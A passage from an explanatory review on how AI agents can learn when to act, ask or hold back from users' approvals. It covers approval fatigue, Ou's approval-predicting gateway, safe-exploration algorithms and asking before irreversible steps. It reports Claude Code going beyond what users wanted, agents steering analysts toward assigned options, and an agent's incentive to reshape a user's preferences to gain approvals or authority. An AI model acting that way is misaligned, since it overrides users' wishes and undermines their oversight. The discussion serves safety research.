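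Anthropic examined sessions from people's own projects that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

### Approval over months of real work

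*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed for real software. The 400 reviewers had each judged at least ten such changes. Between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, comments per review fell by 22%, and the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

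Reviewers might have approved more because they had learned that the agents' code was good, because their backlog was growing, or because they had stopped looking closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit combined with a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. They argue that someone who had merely come to trust the code would still inspect it as thoroughly. However, better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the agents received updates during the seven-month study. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not determine which explanation was right.

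They did rule out some alternative explanations. The changes did not get smaller over time, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell while approval of agents' code rose. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same, so an agent can't correct for fatigue by discounting everyone's later approvals by the same amount.

This weakness is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes earlier research which found that few people read the permission screens for phone apps, and that people tend to accept dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Agents make the problem worse because the action itself may not contain the information a user needs to judge it. For example, a command to upload a file looks harmless to a user who doesn't know what the agent copied into it earlier.

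### How much an approval is worth

An approval's value as evidence depends on r, the probability that the user would refuse an unwanted action. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Paul wants an action, and Paul refuses 1% of the actions he wants. The table shows how sure the assistant should be after he approves or refuses, using catch rates from the two experiments as rough guides to r.

| Catch rate, r | Possible situation | After "allow" | After "deny" |
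|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Late in a long session | 90.4% | 64% |
| 13.6% | Average in Anthropic's trial | 91.2% | 40% |
| 60% | Approving every action in Yan's experiment | 95.7% | 13% |
| 100% | Perfect attention | 100% | 8% |

Given the catch rate in Anthropic's trial, one approval raises the assistant's confidence by barely more than a percentage point. Ten would raise it to about 97% if each were a separate judgment, but the assistant should treat ten clicks in the same distracted minute as closer to one. A denial is much stronger evidence, because people who click "allow" by default have to stop and think before they click anything else.

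An agent can look for signs that an approval was deliberate. It should give more weight to an approval Paul gave after opening the fare conditions, or in a session where he also refused or edited something. It should give almost no weight to a fast click on the sixtieth prompt of the day.

Even a deliberate approval covers less than it might seem to. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what employees wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite the change's history, or approval of one action as approval of a similar one. An agent that learns from approvals can make the same error on a larger scale. When Paul approves a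 $40 fare after reading the conditions, his approval is good evidence that he accepts that fare, weaker evidence that he would accept a $90 fare, and little evidence that he would be happy for the assistant to buy either without asking.

### What the agent no longer sees

When an agent uses what it has learned to act without asking, it loses some of the evidence it could learn from. While the assistant asks Paul before buying train tickets, it sees every "allow" and "deny", but once it buys them without asking, it no longer finds out what he would have said. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. Banks have it too, because they find out whether an applicant repays a loan only if they grant it.

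Suppose the assistant considers 1,000 purchases for Paul in a year. It asks about 100 of them, and he refuses 20. It makes the other 900 without asking. He would have refused 18 of these, but he notices only six and complains about three. The log contains three complaints in 900 purchases, or 0.3%, but the true rate of false allows is 2%. In the earlier example, Paul accepted at most a 0.2% chance of an unwanted purchase, so the assistant would seem close to his limit while exceeding it tenfold.

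He refused 20% of the purchases the assistant asked about, but it asked about them because they were doubtful, so his refusal rate for the other 900 should be much lower. The assistant can't tell how much lower from his answers. The log also omits the actions the assistant decides against.

If the assistant counts each uncontested purchase as an approval, the problem gets worse over time. After three complaints in 900 purchases, it will ask less often, which leaves it with fewer answers and more silence. A standing allow-rule has the same effect. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" in June gives the agent no further answers about those commands, though the files on the computer may be very different by December.

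### Predicting when users will step in

An agent that acts on its own can still learn from a user's interruptions. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operated a web browser. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as searching for a flight within a budget, and chose the other ten themselves. Participants could pause the agent or take over at any step. The 400 recordings contain over 4,200 actions.

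The researchers sorted participants by how often and how late they stepped in, how much they did themselves, and whether they handed control back. They found four groups. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Hands-on" users intervened often and took turns with the agent. "Collaborative" users made brief corrections, usually earlier in the task, and handed control back. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

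Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. Each model received the task history, the current web page and the agent's proposed action. Users intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps. The best model was right 85.3% of the time, the same accuracy as always predicting no intervention.

But accuracy is a poor measure here because it gives equal weight to a missed intervention and a needless question. The table shows what would happen if an agent asked the user whenever the model predicted an intervention.

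| Method | Accuracy | Questions asked | Interventions anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0 | 0 of 37 |
| Best trained model | 85.3% | 16 | 8 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 68.1% | 75 | 16 of 37 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 251 | 37 of 37 |

If a well-timed question prevents the whole loss, the trained model is the best of the four when a missed intervention is between about two and seven times as bad as a question. Above about eight times, the agent should ask at every step. Ingrid considers an unwanted purchase 50 times as bad as a question, so for decisions like that even she would be better off being asked at every step than relying on this model's predictions.

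Knowing the user's style seemed to improve predictions. The researchers trained separate versions of the model on the hands-on, collaborative and takeover groups, and the first two did better on their own group than the other versions did. The takeover version, whose training data contained only 11 interventions, did not. All the tests used new tasks from the same pool of participants, so they don't show how well the models would predict for people outside that pool.

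In a live trial, 16 people used an agent that asked for help only when the model predicted an intervention. On average, they rated it 36.8% higher than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Only four of the 16 had used both agents, and the trial did not measure how many unwanted actions either agent took.

The study is also more about the agent's competence than users' risk tolerance. Participants often stepped in because the agent was stuck on a drop-down menu or had ignored a price limit. About 58% of the tasks they chose themselves were information searches, in which a mistake changes nothing in the world.

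The researchers left the hands-off users out of both training and testing because these users made no interventions to predict. Some of them may have been happy with everything the agent did, and others may not have been watching. An agent would treat the two groups very differently if it could tell them apart, but their recordings look the same.

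## A model that learns the boundary from approvals and follows its changes

Guo and colleagues trained their models on groups of people and then left them unchanged. An agent that works for Paul for years has to learn from Paul, apply each answer to similar cases, and detect when he changes his mind. Ou sets out the mathematics for this kind of agent. Ou proposes a gateway, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

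### From approvals to a probability

The gateway describes each case by its action (the tool, the details of the request and what it would affect) and its context, such as the task and the session so far. The model assumes that the user has a hidden score, f, for every case. It turns the score into a probability of approval, Φ(f), which is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below f. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 50%, 84% and 98%.

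The agent never sees f and has answers for only a few of the possible cases, so it fills in the rest with a Gaussian process, a method for estimating an unknown function from a few observations. The process starts with a bell curve of plausible scores for every case and a similarity for every pair of cases. Each answer shifts and narrows the curve for its own case and, to a lesser extent, the curves for similar cases. Ou calculates similarity by multiplying three numbers, which measure how alike the actions are, how alike the contexts are and how close in time the cases occurred. If any of the three is low, an earlier answer has almost no effect on the estimate for a new case.

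Suppose the assistant knows nothing about Paul and starts with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every action. He then approves a $40 train ticket. The estimated chance that he would approve the same ticket again rises from 50% to 67%. The estimate rises to 63% for another ticket with a similarity of 0.8, but only to 52% for an email with a similarity of 0.1. A denial would have lowered the estimates by the same amounts.

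In Ou's examples, approval to write a file in a project's source folder counts towards allowing one in its test folder, and refusal of a database command that deletes a table counts against one that empties it. But the developer has to choose which features make actions similar, and features that are easy to record can leave out important differences. The gateway treats two emails to the same client as similar even if the user confirms a meeting in one and resigns from the project in the other.

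### Working out one prediction

For a new case, the model estimates the score as μ, and the standard deviation σ measures its uncertainty. The probability of approval is approximately Φ(μ/√(1+σ²)).

In the earlier example, Ingrid's assistant should act above 98%, hold back below 10% and ask in between. Suppose a fare has μ = 2.5 for her. If the assistant has seen many similar fares, σ might be 0.5. Then √(1 + 0.25) is 1.12, 2.5 / 1.12 is 2.24, and Φ(2.24) is 98.7%, so it buys the ticket. If it has seen hardly any, σ might be 2. The divisor is then 2.24, the result is 1.12, and the probability is 86.8%, so it asks.

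| Best estimate, μ | Uncertainty, σ | Probability of approval | Ingrid's assistant should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 98.7% | Act |
| 2.5 | 2 | 86.8% | Ask |
| −2 | 0.5 | 3.7% | Hold back |
| −2 | 2 | 18.6% | Ask |

Uncertainty lowers a high probability because overestimating the score changes the probability more than underestimating it does. If the true score is above 2.5, the chance of approval can rise only from 99.4% to 100%. But with σ at 2, there is an 11% chance that the true score is below 0, in which case Ingrid would probably refuse. Uncertainty raises a low probability for the same reason in reverse. The gateway therefore asks about unfamiliar actions without a special rule, and a tool with no history starts in the ask band.

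Paul's upper threshold was 99.8%. At μ = 2.5, his assistant would have to ask no matter how much data it had, because even perfect knowledge of the score gives a probability of only 99.4%.

Ou tuned those thresholds in simulation to keep false allows under a cap, and the gateway doesn't learn them from the user's answers. Ou calls f "risk tolerance", but f, like any approval, also reflects the user's wants, trust and attention. The developer therefore still needs another way to find out how much Paul minds a mistake compared with being asked a question.

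### Results with simulated users

Ou tested the gateway on simulated users because no public dataset follows one person's decisions about an agent over time. The tests covered 18 tools, eight levels of sensitivity and seven kinds of task. Each user had a fixed view of how acceptable each action was, and a level of trust that grew gradually but reset abruptly after 750 decisions. While trust was low, the user also vetoed actions that were both irreversible and sensitive.

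Each of the six runs had 1,500 decisions. The gateway learned from the first 560, and Ou tuned the thresholds once during the next 490. For the last 450, the thresholds stayed fixed while the model kept learning. The comparison system learned about each tool separately.

| Result | Decisions 561–1,050 | Decisions 1,051–1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided without asking | 68.4% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy of those decisions | 97.3% | 99.7% |
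| False-allow rate | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy when learning each tool separately | 68.8% | 70.5% |

The similarities account for much of the gateway's advantage. On one combination it had never asked about, writing a file to a test folder, it decided correctly 98.7% of the time. The comparison system did so 66.7% of the time, with a spread consistent with four runs being entirely right and two entirely wrong.

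The 68% includes actions that the gateway blocked, so it is not directly comparable with Ou's target of approving 85–90% of actions automatically. Over the last 940 decisions, the gateway asked 508 questions, about 1.8 times fewer than an agent that always asks. (The shares in the table imply only about 315 questions, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

Nearly all the mistakes in the middle phase seem to have been false allows. A rate of 2.4% would be too high for Ingrid, who accepts at most a 2% chance of an unwanted purchase even in the most doubtful case. The later rate of 0.3% would suit her but not Paul, whose limit is 0.2%.

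The gateway's probabilities were also poorly calibrated. They differed from the true ones by about 19 percentage points on average, mainly because the model was underconfident about cases far from its data. An underconfident gateway asks too often, which is the safer error, and tuning the thresholds can partly make up for it. But a threshold tuned this way doesn't measure the user's risk tolerance, because a predicted 85% might really be 98%. Setting the threshold directly to Ingrid's 98% would make the agent ask her about many purchases it could safely make.

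All these results come from simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. The simulation generated approvals with the same normal-curve formula that the gateway used to interpret them, and the gateway had access to every feature that mattered except trust and the veto. No simulated user had approval fatigue or misread a prompt. If Paul clicks "allow" without reading, the gateway will learn to assign high scores to actions he doesn't want, with more confidence after each click.

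### Why uncertain cases taught the gateway no more than random ones

An agent that asked only inside the ask band, where Ou expected questions to be most informative, predicted the user's boundary correctly 76.5% of the time. An agent that asked the same number of questions at random did so 78.4% of the time. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but random questions also did slightly better in a follow-up test with five runs per condition. For users who never changed suddenly, random questions scored 83.9% and questions inside the band scored 80.6%. For users who did, the scores were 76.2% and 75.8%.

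Ou puts this down to the gateway's failure to recheck actions it had become sure of.

The least predictable answer is also not always the most useful, because a 50% prediction can mean either that the agent has no idea what Paul thinks or that it knows he approves such actions about half the time. In the first case, with μ = 0 and σ = 3, his answer provides about 0.67 bits of information about his score. In the second, with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, it provides about 0.005 bits. A better rule would choose questions by how much they reveal about the score, and give extra weight to cases the agent hasn't checked recently. Ou proposes such a rule but leaves it to future work. Occasional random checks would also help.

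### Old answers and sudden changes

People can judge the same thing differently a few weeks apart. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, collected 7,182 ratings of research ideas from 57 researchers and found that the researchers rated the same idea 0.61 points higher later. There is no reason to expect a user's approvals of an agent's actions to be steadier, although rating an idea is different from letting an agent spend money.

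Ou gives older answers less weight to follow drift, which is gradual or sudden change in what a user would approve. The similarity in time between two cases is e^(−d/λ), where d is the number of decisions between them and λ sets how quickly old answers lose weight. If λ is 100, an answer keeps 37% of its weight after 100 decisions and 14% after 200. Paul's approval of one train ticket raised the estimate for a similar ticket to 63%. That estimate falls to 55% after 100 decisions and to 52% after 200.

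A rate that suits every kind of action is hard to find. Suppose one in 50 of the assistant's decisions concerns a hotel. With λ at 100, all Paul's past answers about hotels together never count for more than about 2.5 recent answers, however long he uses the assistant. By the earlier estimate, the assistant needs about 12 observed decisions to judge someone's caution in one domain reasonably well. Reaching a total weight of 12 would require a λ of almost 600, and the assistant would then react slowly if Paul became stricter about the emails it sends every day. Separate rates for rare and frequent actions would help.

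Fading also handles sudden change badly, because the old answers outweigh the new ones for some time. Ou suggests instead using only the most recent answers or detecting when the change happens. A detector continually compares whether the latest answers are better explained by the user behaving as before or by a change.

Suppose Paul has been approving 97% of fares. The assistant assumes that before each decision there is a 1 in 200 chance that he suddenly changes and starts approving only half. If he denies one fare, the probability that he has changed is about 8%. A second denial in a row raises it to 60%, and a third to 96%. At that point the assistant can set aside most of the old answers and ask about fares again.

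However, this works only while the assistant is still asking, since Paul can't deny fares that it buys without asking. His approvals will soon show if he becomes more relaxed about something it still asks about, but the more dangerous change, when he becomes more cautious about fares it already buys alone, is harder to detect. In principle, old evidence could fade until those fares return to the ask band, but fading didn't solve the problem in Ou's simulation, and Ou notes that it does not by itself generate new questions.

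### Why experienced users approve more

The simulated users became more permissive as their trust grew. Real users of Claude Code seem to do the same in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the earlier figures on automatic approval and interruptions. The rise in automatic approval, from about 20% of sessions to over 40%, was gradual and took until a user's 750th session or so. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.)

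At least three changes in a user could lead to more automatic approval. Suppose a programmer thinks 97% of the agent's actions are acceptable, loses 1 from a prompt and would lose 50 from a bad action. The programmer's threshold for automatic approval is 98%, so prompts are still worthwhile. The table shows three such changes and what the programmer would do in two new situations after each one.

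| Change | Estimate of acceptable actions | Threshold | Automatic approval with an unfamiliar agent? | Automatic approval when not watching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater trust in this agent | 99% | 98% | No | Yes |
| Greater risk tolerance: errors matter half as much | 97% | 96% | Yes | Yes |
| Different supervision: watching the agent halves the loss | 97% | 96% | Yes | No |

Only greater risk tolerance would carry over to both situations. An agent that took the third programmer's settings as evidence of risk tolerance might delete files overnight, when nobody was there to stop it.

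Anthropic favours an explanation that combines growing trust with a change in how people supervise the agent. The increase in interruptions suggests that greater risk tolerance isn't the whole explanation, since people who minded errors less would have less reason to stop the agent.

The interruptions aren't clear evidence of careful supervision either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% as users changing what they wanted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

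Some of the increase may come from the change of mode, because a user who has turned off prompts can object to an action only by interrupting. If sessions in both modes had equally many turns, the change of mode could explain the whole rise only if users interrupted about 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% under manual approval. A gap that large seems unlikely, so something else probably contributed.

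Some users' risk tolerance may not have changed at all. Claude Code asks about each action by default, so a person who wanted fewer prompts from the start might take weeks to change the setting. The experienced users are also a selected group, because people who disliked the agent and gave up early count only among the new users. The data on automatic approval covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five sessions a day.

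A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that people made around 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A user can therefore delegate the steps and still want to choose the goal. Ou's gateway could represent this by treating plans and commands as dissimilar actions, but a single automatic approval rate would hide the difference between them.

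### When the agent influences the answers

All these methods treat the user's answers as information about the user, but answers can also reflect what the agent recommended. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how strong this effect can be. In their trial, 50 people experienced in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent, estimated whether a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme raised productivity, and then recommended expanding or ending it.

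The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know its side had been assigned. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because each option was equally likely to be favoured, the agent's support raised an option's average share of choices from 14% to 86%, or 72 percentage points. It was as if the analysts followed the agent in about 72% of decisions and their own views in the rest.

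Its effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

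Suppose Paul prefers refundable fares, and his assistant argues for the cheaper nonrefundable one each time. If he gave in as often as those analysts, he would choose the nonrefundable fare 60% of the time. The log would then show that he usually accepts nonrefundable fares, and an assistant that learned from it would recommend them with more confidence. Asking Paul afterwards might not reveal the problem. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

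Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible and the agent seems to have improved the work in other ways. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. Someone who relies on a competent assistant for a decision that could reasonably go either way may be using their time well. But their choice is poor evidence of what they would have wanted without the assistant.

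The effect may also be weaker for delegated actions. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) describes the task as relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. The data was synthetic, and the participants were new to farming. Paul knows more about his own travel than they knew about the cooperative, and he would be spending his own money. The researchers had also told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have to do.

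Even without that instruction, agents favor some options over others. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An approval prompt also usually presents a single option before the user has expressed a view. The assistant could get better evidence by asking Paul which fare he prefers before it recommends one, or by giving the best argument for each.

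### Which version of the user to satisfy

The trial measured choices made during one task, so it doesn't show whether the agent changed anyone's preferences permanently. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what follows if an agent can do that. In the usual mathematical model of an agent's task, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from a fixed formula. The paper's model lets the formula change too. It includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions in the state, so an action can affect how the person will judge later actions.

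In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want. The first one earns −100 by his current preferences, but it also makes him enjoy them, so each one after that earns +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur breaks even on the second step and is ahead from the third. The best policy by that measure is to convert him, though he would have objected at the start.

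An assistant trained to get as many approvals as possible over several months would have a similar incentive. It could lose a few approvals at first by pressing Paul to accept nonrefundable fares, then gain many more once he stopped objecting. Ou's gateway has no such incentive because it predicts approvals and doesn't plan how to increase them. The risk comes from training the rest of the agent, including how it words its requests, to maximise approvals.

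Shortening the agent's planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent this. An agent that considers only the next response can't benefit from persuading Paul gradually, but it may find that a misleading prompt gets more clicks today. An agent that plans further ahead could learn that such prompts make Paul trust it less. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count, and find a weakness in each. The table restates them in terms of a user's approval.

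| Whose approval counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The agent gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end, looking back | Earlier objections don't count, so the incentive is even stronger |
| The user at the start | Early wishes become fixed, and satisfying them can still change the user |
| The user as they would have become without the agent | The agent can't help the user's views improve, and unwanted influence is still possible |
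| The user at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| The user's next response only | The agent is less capable and can still exploit quick effects |
| One version of the user that the developer considers right | Someone has to choose it, and satisfying it can still change the user |
| Every version the user could become, none worse off than without the agent | Inaction may be the only option left |

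*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that if preferences can change, an agent's goal is not fully defined until someone decides which preferences should count. More approvals can improve the estimate of what the user would approve today, but they can't settle that question.

For permissions, a partial answer is to treat a move toward more oversight differently from a move toward less. If Paul asks to see every purchase, the assistant should comply at once. If his approvals suggest that he has become more relaxed, it should discount those that followed its own recommendations, and widen its authority only after it asks him in neutral terms and he agrees. Someone like Ingrid, who really has relaxed, would get some needless questions, but this would stop the assistant from gaining authority through its own persuasion.

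The rule would not help with another example from Carroll and colleagues. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Nobody has persuaded her, and the new request is clear, but it is the kind she asked the assistant to refuse.

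## Testing a user's limits without costly mistakes

An agent can learn what a user would accept by asking, which takes the user's attention, or by acting, which can do harm. To find out whether Paul minds a $90 nonrefundable train ticket, for example, it can show him the ticket first, or buy it and see how he reacts. Researchers have developed several ways for an agent to learn while limiting the harm. They have proved mathematical guarantees for these methods, but under assumptions that suit websites and machines better than people.

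### Keeping the total above a safe baseline

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward from the one it picked. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, added a default option that the agent already knows well. In their example, a company wants to try new versions of its landing page but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. The constraint is:

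total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t

Here μ₀ is the average reward of the default option and α is the largest acceptable shortfall, which is 10% for the company.

Every round with the default adds αμ₀ to a budget for experiments. The algorithm picks the most promising option, then checks whether the budget would stay above zero even if that option and all earlier experiments were as bad as the data allow. If so, it tries the option; otherwise it uses the default. Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint holds throughout, with a probability the designer can set. The constraint slows learning, and halving α doubles their upper bound on the extra reward the agent gives up.

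Average rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so the worst a new page can do is earn nothing, and nine rounds of the default build enough budget to try one unknown page. With an unwanted ticket, however, Ingrid would lose 50 and Paul would lose 500. Suppose the assistant's default is to ask before each booking, which was worth 8.9 to both of them in the earlier example. Each of those bookings adds 0.89 to the budget, so the assistant must make 66 of them for Ingrid and 571 for Paul before it can be sure that one unwanted ticket won't break the constraint.

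The guarantee covers average rewards, so bad luck can still push the actual total below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the agent actually receives, but assumes that the default always gives a known reward. If the default's rewards also depend on luck, no agent can guarantee that its total will never fall below what the default would actually have received, according to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) predicts rewards from the features of each option, which suits an assistant better because it rarely sees exactly the same purchase twice.

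All these versions add gains and losses together, but a user may not. Paul is unlikely to feel that 571 good bookings entitle the assistant to a bad one. No number of cheap flights will make up for sending a confidential file to the wrong client, especially for the client whose file it was. These versions also require the assistant to see how each action turned out, but Paul notices and reports only some of the bad outcomes.

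### Expanding outward from safe actions

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, set a stricter condition, which applies to every trial instead of the total:

f(xₜ) ≥ h, for every trial t

The function f gives the true score of each action, and h is the lowest acceptable score. Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a few actions known to be safe. It estimates f with a Gaussian process, as Ou's gateway does, and assumes a limit on how quickly f can change between similar actions. It then tries only actions predicted with high confidence to score at least h. Among these, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains, it chooses from actions that might be the best available and actions that might show that a neighbouring one is also safe. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendations and on electrical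 stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting can hurt the patient.

Suppose the assistant uses this method to find out how expensive a train ticket it can buy for Ingrid. In Ou's model, a score of 2 means about a 98% chance of approval, so h is 2. Her score for a $40 ticket is 3, and the assistant assumes that it falls by at most 0.05 for each extra dollar. A $60 ticket must then score at least 2, so it is safe to try. The steps get shorter as the assistant approaches her limit. If the $60 ticket scores 2.8, the assistant can go up to $76, and if a $76 ticket scores 2.2, it can go up to $80.

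The guarantee depends on the score falling no faster than the assumed slope. If the assistant had assumed a drop of at most 0.02 per dollar, it would have gone straight to a $90 ticket, whose real score could be as low as 0.5, or a 69% chance of approval. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) acknowledges that the slope can be hard to estimate in real applications. Some versions of SafeOpt use only the Gaussian process, without an assumed slope, but their guarantee then depends on which actions the developer treats as similar.

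People's limits can also be abrupt. Ingrid's standing instruction let the assistant buy train tickets under $200, so it can't infer much about a $201 ticket from her view of a $199 one. SafeOpt also explores in small steps, so if Ingrid would refuse most tickets between $80 and $250 but welcome a $300 flight, the assistant will never reach the flight. And a click gives much less information than the exact scores in this example. Telling a score of 2.2 from one of 1.8 means distinguishing a refusal rate of 1.4% from one of 3.6%, which takes hundreds of answers.

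A recent successor, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), is for agents that pursue a goal through actions with partly random results. It estimates how dangerous each situation is and gives a range for the estimate. A situation is "pessimistically" safe if even the top of the range is below the danger limit, and "optimistically" safe if only the bottom is. An assistant could act in the pessimistically safe cases and ask about those that are only optimistically safe, which would give it something like an ask band. The developer still has to decide how wide to make the range.

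### Asking before irreversible steps

When an agent's next action is permanent and unlike anything it has done before, it can't explore by small steps, but it can ask someone. Several researchers have studied when it should ask.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the things an agent might change into free, locked and unknown. The agent treats unknown things as locked until the user permits a change. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot first works out which permissions could affect its plan, and ignores a box and a door that no good route involves. If it can interrupt the user only once, it asks the question with the smallest worst-case shortfall compared with the best question it could have asked.

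Sometimes the agent has no plan that it knows is permitted. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the fewest questions that will either find one or show that none exists. Suppose the assistant has two ways to get Paul to Lisbon on time. Both involve moving his Thursday meeting, and there is a 50% chance he will allow that. One plan also uses his loyalty points, and the other gives an agency his passport number. There is a 60% chance he will allow each of these. If the assistant always asks next for the permission Paul is most likely to give, it will ask 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the meeting, it will average 1.7, because a "no" rules out both plans.

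The agent will never make a change the user has forbidden, as long as its list of possible changes is complete and the user answers correctly. Neither condition is certain with Paul. The assistant may not know that moving the meeting would also cancel a colleague's train booking, and so wouldn't ask about it. Permission can also depend on circumstances. For example, Paul would let the agency have his passport number for this trip but not keep it on file. Zhang and colleagues mention such conditions but leave them out of their main method.

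Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that doesn't need a list of possible harms. It keeps enough of the most probable models of how the world works to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It hands the decision to a human mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody told it that the event was bad. The agent also asks for help less and less often, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

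For an assistant, this would mean leaving the first permanent deletion of a client's folder to Paul. But once Paul has deleted one himself, the theorem no longer rules out the assistant deleting another. The proof also assumes that one of the agent's models is exactly right, and no computer could run the full method.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the chance of getting through every decision without a catastrophe, meaning an irreparable error. The chances for each decision multiply, so an agent that is 99.9% safe on each one has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions safely. The paper proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even when its mentor never would. This is because the right answer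 in one kind of situation may not help the agent find the right answer in another, so it has to guess in any kind of situation it hasn't asked about.

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a fairly simple policy and similar situations call for similar actions. Under these conditions, the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues asks the mentor whenever a situation is too different from the ones it has already asked about, which limits how bad a single mistake can be. It also asks at random, even in familiar situations, which corrects its overall picture of what the mentor would do and so limits the number of mistakes.

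*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also do useful work and can never start over. If the agent makes T decisions and needs n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on how many questions it asks grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows this limit as a share of all decisions, ignoring its constants.

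| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share asked about in 10,000 decisions | Share asked about in 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% |

Plaut and colleagues call this growth "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and nobody knows how to build one.

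A human user differs from the mentors in these models in two more ways. The mentor in the 2024 paper has a fixed policy and should almost always be safe, but Paul changes his mind and gets tired. The mentors in both papers also show the agent what they would do, while a user answering an approval prompt judges what the agent proposes to do. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never carry it out themselves. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial might not have typed them. For severe actions, asking "Which of these files should I delete?" is therefore closer to the theory than asking "Allow deletion?"

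### How many clean cases are enough

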